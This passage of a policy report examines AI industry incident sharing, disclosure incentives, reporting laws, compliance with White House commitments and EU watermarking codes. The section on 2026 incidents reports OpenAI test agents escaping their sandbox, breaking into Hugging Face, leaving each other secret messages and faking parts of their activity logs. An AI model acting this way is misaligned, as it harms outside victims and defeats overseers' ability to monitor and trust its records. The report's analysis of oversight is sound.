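The agreement also leaves out some important developers, such as xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies. In February the FMF planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still said it was working towards this.

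### Model copying and commercial interest

Companies have given far more detail about one threat, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also use the technique to copy a model's abilities cheaply. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called for coordinated action by companies and policymakers.

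Within two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect such copying, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and recommended defences.

The companies share a commercial interest here. US authorities estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Both motives favour cooperation, so this case can't show which mattered more.

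Blame may affect what companies disclose as much as money does. A company that reports copying is the victim, so speaking out does its reputation little harm, and it has a reason to publicise the problem because it wants the government's help. Members may share just as much about biological risks privately, but they have reasons to keep quiet about them in public. The jailbreak collections are some evidence that members share flaws in their own products, although the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so everyone gains from a warning.

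A better test would be an incident that embarrassed one company and gave its rivals no reason to join in. Several such incidents came to light in the summer of 2026.

### How the 2026 escapes became public

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced a few days later that its own models had done it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

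The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days of OpenAI. Disclosure may have become less embarrassing once OpenAI had gone first. The two companies may also have searched their records after reading about OpenAI's case and found incidents they hadn't noticed. If so, detection caused the delay, and a better sharing agreement would have helped only by prompting the search earlier.

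Other details came out more slowly. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff described how the agents had cooperated, according to Fortune (2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation late that month, but OpenAI had limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. The public therefore learned in detail what the agents did, but much less about when OpenAI knew.

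In early September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents had taken over a German website. The company had not disclosed it. Nearly everything the public learned came from a victim, journalists, outside researchers and the companies' own announcements, with delays ranging from days to more than three months.

The FMF agreement could have covered these escapes, because its capabilities of concern include acting autonomously. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI used it to warn other members. Hugging Face was not a member, so a warning through the FMF would not have reached the company that needed it most.

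### Liability, reputation and antitrust law

A company that discloses an incident gives regulators and people who might sue it something to work with. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI's disclosure. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and that being caught hiding it would cost $20 million. If p is the chance that someone else reveals it, silence costs 20p million dollars on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if

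p > 5 / 20 = 25%.

An attack on another company has a victim who may notice, so the chance that outsiders will find out on their own is fairly high. That chance is close to zero when a model misbehaves in a test and harms nobody outside. We should therefore expect companies to disclose attacks much more often than test incidents, even if the test incidents are just as informative about what could go wrong later.

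AI companies also cite antitrust law as a reason for not sharing incidents with one another. In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a court can treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Legal uncertainty may be a bigger problem for start-ups, which have less money for legal reviews.

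Antitrust law is probably a real obstacle, but a smaller one than the companies' requests for an exemption suggest. The FMF has run its exchange since 2025 without an exemption. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters that the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

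In July 2026, US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith, while keeping the bans on price-fixing and other anticompetitive conduct (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supported the bill, saying companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026). By September, senators had tried to attach the proposal to an annual defence bill.

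On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing AI development and asking the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

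The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own work. Their complaint concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of information about incidents, so a ruling in their favour need not affect the FMF's exchange. But they cite public statements by chief executives as evidence of collusion, which is likely to make cautious lawyers warier of private conversations too.

The dispute may also have made a narrow exemption harder to pass. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Banks-Schiff bill would not allow.

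### How aviation and cybersecurity handled the same obstacles

Warnings shared through the FMF's exchange can fail to reach companies outside it. Airlines had a similar problem in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

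The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

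That protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and airlines have a separate legal duty to report accidents. The FMF argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to mandatory reporting. The aviation example supports this for near misses, but it doesn't support keeping serious accidents confidential.

AI companies would find it harder to keep reports anonymous than aviation does. Thousands of pilots at many airlines can report the same kind of mistake, but if one of six developers reported an escape by an unusually capable agent, insiders could probably guess which one. Aviation reports also come from individuals, whereas the FMF's exchange runs between companies, whose lawyers can decide what to share. The closest equivalent in AI may be whistleblower protection. California's frontier AI law forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report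 catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels for them.

Cybersecurity is a closer model for sharing between companies. Since the late 1990s, US industries such as banking have run information sharing and analysis centres, which collect details of attacks from members and pass on warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the threat information they shared. It also kept that information out of public records and limited regulators' use of it against the companies. The Banks-Schiff bill takes a similar approach to antitrust.

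Legal protection did not guarantee that companies would share information. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a major contributor had stopped sharing. An antitrust exemption for AI might remove one obstacle to sharing incidents, but companies would still need an incentive to share them.

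### Databases that rely on the news

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of harm from AI. It opened in 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review each one and group it with others about the same event. By 2025 the database had recorded more than 1,000 incidents, most of them from press coverage.

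The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news stories. One entry, *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press reports about the FMF's work against the copying of AI models. The companies did not have to file anything, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the entry as its official view.

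Neither source depends on developers to file reports. Companies publish accounts of misuse on their own websites, at times they choose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, for example, appeared on 30 September 2026 and described copying that had begun in the first week of July. Volunteers can add such accounts to a database later. Public records are therefore much more likely to include a deepfake scam or a chatbot's harmful advice than a failure inside a laboratory. A rise in recorded incidents could reflect more press attention as well as more harm.

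In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, describe the event, the harm and the system involved. If authorities in different countries use it, they can combine their data. But the framework is voluntary, and it does not specify which incidents companies must report.

### Reporting duties in law

California was the first US state to make frontier developers report incidents. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect in January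 2026.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

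That last category was probably the closest fit. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the METR and Redwood investigation that Mission Local described. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so one could argue it was not designed to provoke deception. It is harder to say whether the agents had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law leaves the developer to make that judgment first.

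The FMF recommends precise definitions, tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, so that authorities don't receive more reports than they can use. California's law, SB 53, largely follows that advice, but it did not cover the year's best-known AI incident. This complicates the prediction that laws work better when they define the duty precisely, because a precise definition can also be too narrow. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed the stricter bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened.

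New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on California's, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice for these models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether developers must report a model's escape during testing, because the Act generally excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market.

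There is little evidence so far of what companies have filed. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the state will begin publishing anonymised summaries only in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the first summary lists no incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell whether none met the reporting threshold or companies failed to report some that did.

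Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state may therefore learn about some dangerous behaviour even when no single event is reportable. However, Ziosi and colleagues list getting enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks. In November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*.

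## Do membership and precise wording predict which promises are kept?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body that runs the incident-sharing agreement, published the most evidence of keeping their 2023 promises to the White House. They also signed early and build some of the most capable models, so membership may not be the reason. Precise wording seems to have mattered less to whether companies kept a promise than the cost of keeping it. Its clearest benefit was that outsiders could agree on whether a company had kept a promise.

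### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House set out its eight commitments in a three-page document that did not define what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: security controls for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The team ignored leaks and press reports, and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

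Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the other 117. Two people choosing yes or no by coin flip would agree about half the time, so 76% is weaker agreement than it sounds. The disputed scores average about seven per company, which is enough to change the order of companies with similar totals.

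OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each), and IBM (53%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 53% in the full paper, which they revised in September 2025, and averages of 52% and 54% in abstracts for two conferences.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
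| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The full version also gives a figure of 17% for protecting model weights. The difference from 23% is due entirely to Palantir, a data analysis company that does not develop frontier models. Palantir is counted as meeting all three indicators by default in the 23% figure and none in the 17% figure. Leaving it out gives 18%.

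### Members and early signatories

The six FMF members had the top six scores. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,008, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. Members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September signatories, 69% to 45%.

A small part of the membership gap is circular. Wang and colleagues gave every FMF member two points for belonging, because the FMF is a forum where companies share risk information. Removing those two indicators for all 16 companies narrows the gap from 34 points to about 30.

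The larger problem is that the early signatories and the FMF members are almost the same companies.

| | FMF members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 6 companies, average 74% | Inflection, 37% |
| Signed September 2023 | None | 8 companies, average 45% |
| Signed July 2024 | None | Apple, 13% |

Only Inflection, a chatbot start-up, signed in July 2023 without ever joining the FMF. It scored 38 points below the six members that signed at the same time and eight points below the average September signatory. This is weak evidence that membership helped and signing early did not, because Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, before the scoring. A firm in that position would probably have published little even if it had joined the FMF.

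Apple is also a poor guide because the White House announced its signature only five months before scoring ended (White House, 2024). The other non-members average 44%.

Amazon and Meta offer a slightly better test, because they signed in July 2023 but joined the FMF only in May 2024. They scored 67%, while the four founding members averaged 78%. The gap could mean that the benefit of membership grows with time, or that the keenest companies founded the FMF. Scores for Amazon and Meta from early 2024, before they joined, would help separate the two explanations.

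Membership could help by giving companies shared guidance. Wang and colleagues note that the FMF has published technical reports partly to help firms meet voluntary commitments. However, in one conference version of their paper, they date those reports to 2025, after the scoring period ended, so the reports are unlikely to explain the scores.

Selection is at least as plausible an explanation, because at its launch the FMF limited membership to companies that develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety.

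Wealth alone does not explain the scores well. Apple and Nvidia were among the world's most valuable companies but scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic was far smaller and scored 80%. Frontier development is harder to rule out as an explanation, because all six members build large general-purpose models and sell or distribute them widely. These companies face more questions about dangerous capabilities, which gives them more reason to hire red-teamers and publish the results.

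### Credit for promises that did not apply

Watermarking and provenance had the best average partly because the eight signatories whose flagship models made no audio or images received full marks. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Points awarded by default distort comparisons between companies. Adobe and Inflection each met 11 of the 30 indicators, but Adobe earned its four provenance points by building tools for Content Credentials, while Inflection received four because it generated no images or audio. Palantir received seven of its 14 points by default, including the three for protecting model weights.

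Companies received credit by default for indicators that did not apply to them. Leaving those indicators out lowers the average for companies outside the FMF from 41% to 34%, while members stay at about 74%, so the gap widens from about 33 points to about 40.

Wang and colleagues did not count every inapplicable promise as kept. Inflection lost a point for not adding AI systems to its existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, although it had no bounty. Meta scored zero for protecting model weights, although the team scored it on its flagship model, Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. The commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it could apply to Llama only before each release.

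The White House also had to adjust the commitments to fit new signatories. In July 2023, the commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. A business software company such as Salesforce could have signed that text without ever building a model it covered. In September, the White House changed the threshold to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's current best.

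Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring promises to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because the two companies run different kinds of platform.

### Specific and vague promises

The specific indicators are spread across the whole range of scores. If precise wording led companies to keep their promises, these indicators should have scored higher than the vague ones.

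| Promise | Wording | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Specific | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | Specific | 15 |
| Include AI systems in an existing bug bounty | Specific | 7 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | Specific | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on a list | Specific | 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | 11 |
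| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |

The scores for vague promises depend heavily on how the scorers interpreted them. In the White House text, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues took this to mean giving a named team enough resources and authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection had documented. They were less demanding on protecting children, usually accepting a partnership with a child-protection organisation as enough. Meta earned that point even though, as the researchers acknowledge, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

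Effort and the risk of embarrassment explain the pattern better than precise wording does. The seven indicators on public reporting come from a single commitment, so the same people wrote them at the same time, and most are about equally specific. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes their products. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses, which a company can do in its terms of service. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, and only five published adversarial testing results. That work takes skilled staff, and the results can embarrass the company.

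This matches the prediction, drawn from environmental programmes, that companies adopt the cheap parts of a framework first. Competition may make the expensive parts harder to sustain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals have a market incentive to do the same. The White House scores cannot be used to test this, because they cover only one point in time.

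Precise wording made it easier for outsiders to reach the same verdict. The red-teaming commitment lists a model's ability to copy itself among the risks companies should examine. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Wang and colleagues later gave neither company the point, partly because they too found no evidence of tests for self-replication.

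The same two assessments conflict on OpenAI's bug bounty. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher whom Transformer interviewed, said that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, saying it had extended the programme to model issues. They cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so a later change of policy probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Stein-Perlman blamed the wording of the commitment, under which even a bounty that "excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

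Precision could also matter if a regulator got involved. The commitments had no enforcement clause, but Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The commission could much more easily prove that a company had no bug bounty than that it had failed to "commit generally" to something.

### Silence and the scorers' own criteria

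A zero may mean that a company disclosed nothing rather than that it broke a promise, so the scores depend partly on how much companies disclose. Six of Microsoft's 22 points rest on a summary of its safety policies that it prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Without the summit, Microsoft might have had the same practices but a lower score.

Differences in publishing may also explain some of the gap between early and late signatories. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that published accounts of their progress on the commitments: the seven July 2023 signatories and Salesforce. The July group may therefore have been better at documenting its work, either as well as or instead of being better at doing it.

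The companies' own accounts were not always reliable. Meta said it had kept its information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models, but the team counted only information that companies shared privately. Salesforce cited a bug bounty that did not clearly cover its AI systems. As its example of good practice, the team cited Anthropic's web page, which lists the actions the company has taken on each commitment.

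Wang and colleagues reply reasonably to companies that cite security as the reason for not disclosing their practices. At least one company met each of the three indicators on protecting weights, so companies can say something about these practices without giving attackers a guide.

The team's criteria are harder to defend where they depart from the text. The White House asked companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as two separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one of the two and scored 50%, although either would have satisfied the wording. If either one counts as full compliance, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise, and the average rises from 34% to 50%.

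The scores also depend on how the team weighted the commitments. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and bug bounties for two, because the public reporting commitment was longer. If each commitment counted equally, the average company would score 49% instead of 53%. Changes of this size could alter the order in the middle of the table, but they are too small to remove the FMF members' lead, which is equivalent to about ten indicators per company.

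### Negotiators, contributors and engineers

The drafting of these frameworks differed in who took part and in how exact the result was.

| Framework | Who wrote the text | Precision | Evidence of follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Officials and companies, in negotiation | Mixed | Average score of 53% on published evidence |
| PAI's synthetic media framework | A non-profit that consulted more than 50 organisations | Low | One round of case studies where supporters had promised one a year |
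| C2PA standard | Engineers from member companies | High | Five of 50 image generators used it in 2025 |

The last column can't be used to rank the three processes because the White House figure measures what signatories disclosed, while the C2PA figure covers many companies that never promised to use the standard. A fair comparison would require the share of each framework's signatories that had carried out its main practice after the same length of time, and nobody has collected those figures.

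The number of contributors does not seem to determine how precise a text is, and its purpose probably matters more. PAI's large group settled on loose wording that everyone could accept. C2PA also has hundreds of members, but its specification is exact because software from different companies has to read the same file. A pledge that a president will announce at a ceremony does not need that much detail.

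Companies that would have to do the work took part in all three processes, so their participation can't explain differences between the frameworks. Helping to write the pledge might explain some of the difference within the White House group. The first seven companies agreed the text with officials in July, and the eight that joined in September signed essentially the same promises. If the first seven steered the text towards things they already did, their higher scores would partly reflect the choice of promises. Inflection was among the first seven and scored poorly, but it is only one company and had lost most of its staff.

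Independent experts wrote the EU's two codes, which avoids this problem, but the law behind both could equally explain their record.

Governments can weaken a text as well as strengthen it. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled a ceremony for an order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies because he disliked the draft, even though several companies had planned to send executives. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed the order without a ceremony.

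### A pledge that acquired dates

A newer White House pledge may be a better test of precise wording. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

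The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company must hire an outside safety auditor by the end of December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for missing the deadlines.

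Anyone will be able to check whether a company has announced an auditor by 31 December, whereas outsiders could not check most of the 2023 promises. This promise is precise about hiring an auditor, but a company could keep it while giving the auditor very little access.

The deadlines will also help test whether membership matters, because four of the six signatories are FMF members and two, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not. If all six meet the deadlines, membership will look less important than it did in 2023, although six companies under direct pressure from the White House are a small and unusual sample. If only Nvidia and SpaceX miss them, the case that membership matters will be somewhat stronger, but frontier status could also explain Nvidia's failure, since it mainly sells chips.

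## How does a legal duty behind a voluntary code change its uptake?

Companies that miss the White House accord's deadlines face no penalty. The EU's two codes of practice are also voluntary, but regulators can fine companies that neglect the legal duties behind the codes. The law's effect is clearest for AI-generated text. Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking their models' writing in 2026, although researchers had published a workable method two years earlier. The effect on images is harder to judge because the largest developers were already marking them.

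### How an EU code of practice works

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, meaning companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU, to make their output recognisable to software as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Deployers, meaning organisations that use such systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Act doesn't specify a technique, so companies have to work out what a regulator would accept.

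*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Signatories must normally attach digitally signed metadata to images, audio and video, and also embed an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short passages are exempt. Signatories must also offer a free detector for their own marks.

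A company signs a whole section of the code and can't pick individual commitments, though it may withdraw later. Signatories can rely on the code because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Different national authorities will assess the methods of companies that don't sign. Those companies may have to compare their methods with the code's measures, so the code could affect them too.

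Staying outside the code can still have advantages. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 let a provider use a single marking technique if it meets all four requirements. The code currently requires two layers for most media, so a company that thinks metadata alone is enough may prefer to stay out and argue its case. Signing doesn't give complete protection either, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

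### Google's objections and the final text

Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code over three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants. Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office* describes significant disagreements among industry, civil society and academics.

Google sent the experts 15 complaints about their second draft, published in March 2026. It wanted one layer of marking instead of two. It also opposed a compulsory detector, arguing that a public one could help attackers find weaknesses in a watermark. It said many provisions had no basis in the Act, and warned that the code risked becoming "an unattractive option" for companies.

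The experts gave Google some of what it wanted. The final marking measures no longer include a second, publicly readable watermark, and signatories may use marking tools from suppliers that haven't signed the code. The text is also clearer about which measures are optional. But the experts kept the two layers and the free detector. Google still signed in July, though Massin complained on its behalf that more regulatory complexity could conflict with Europe's competitiveness goals.

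This somewhat supports the prediction that independent drafting matters, since a text that Google controlled would probably have been weaker. But PAI also kept the final say over its framework, and the result was much looser. That may be because PAI needed companies to like its text, whereas the EU's experts were writing for companies that would have to mark their output anyway.

### Signatories of the two codes

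The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed, and about half of them were small, young companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section for providers, but none of them had signed the section for deployers as of the European Commission (2026) list of 18 November. That list did not include Adobe, Amazon, TikTok, xAI, Midjourney or ElevenLabs.

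The earlier code, published in July 2025, helps developers of general-purpose models meet their duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Nearly 1,000 participants joined its first drafting meeting. The two codes share fewer members than one might expect.

| Company | 2025 code for general-purpose AI | 2026 code on AI-generated content (provider section) |
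|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, IBM | Signed | Not on the November list |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Not on the November list |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |

Google and xAI both signed the code in 2025 with strong reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties.

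Meta rejected the whole 2025 code. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If Google was right that the later code also overreached, Kaplan's objections can't fully explain why Meta signed that one.

One likely reason is that the later code required less change from Meta, which already labelled AI content, had its own watermark and sat on C2PA's steering committee. The 2025 code would have committed it to new practices on copyright while authors were suing it for training models on their books.

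The timing of enforcement may have mattered too. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, or until 2027 for existing models, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. Meta signed the labelling code five days before its duties took effect, with possible fines of 3% of turnover, as PPC Land noted, so refusing the first code carried much less immediate risk. But Amazon and IBM signed the first code when enforcement was distant and had not signed the labelling code by November, so the threat of fines doesn't predict signatures well across companies. The content of each code probably explains Meta's choices better.

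Signatories also get a regulator who interprets the text. Some developers' safety protocols contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors have already done so. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories of the 2025 code that they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Companies that made similar promises to the White House had nobody to rule on what they allowed.

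### Watermarks in text

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, choosing from a list of likely candidates. Often several would do equally well, and a random number determines which one is used. To watermark the text, the company replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

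Suppose each free choice is between two equally good words. Someone writing without the key would match each choice half the time by luck, so they would match all four choices in a sentence one time in 16. With 40 choices, the chance is about one in a trillion. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short passages, and on facts and computer code, where there is often only one right answer.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the company is adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act. The watermark uses a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, after trying it on some of Gemini's traffic. The method was therefore available to Anthropic for about two years before the company adopted it. Claude models launched since 2 August carry the watermark from the start.

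Systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, described this as the date from which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce. By then Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of them may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words.

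OpenAI's watermark is even stronger evidence that the law mattered. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that it covers text and code generated in the EU. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark but was holding it back, partly because surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if it were added. If OpenAI had since come to want text watermarks for its own reasons, it would have had little reason to limit them to the EU. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, but it attributes this to having no durable way to limit it by region, not to a belief that everyone should have it.

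The companies also differ in how they treat customers who build on their models. Anthropic watermarks text at the model level, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's API customers have to turn on text watermarking themselves, according to OpenAI's *EU AI Act*. Researchers had already found that images often lost their watermarks in apps built on other companies' models, and the same could happen with text. The code encourages marking at the model level but does not require it. Google had wanted the experts to delete even that, arguing that such methods are less robust and produce worse output.

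### Adobe's compulsory metadata

Adobe did not sign the code but changed its products. Throughout August 2026 it extended Content Credentials across its creative, document and marketing software, so that anything a customer generates or edits with AI carries them automatically, and customers can't turn this off. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) gives new transparency laws as the reason.

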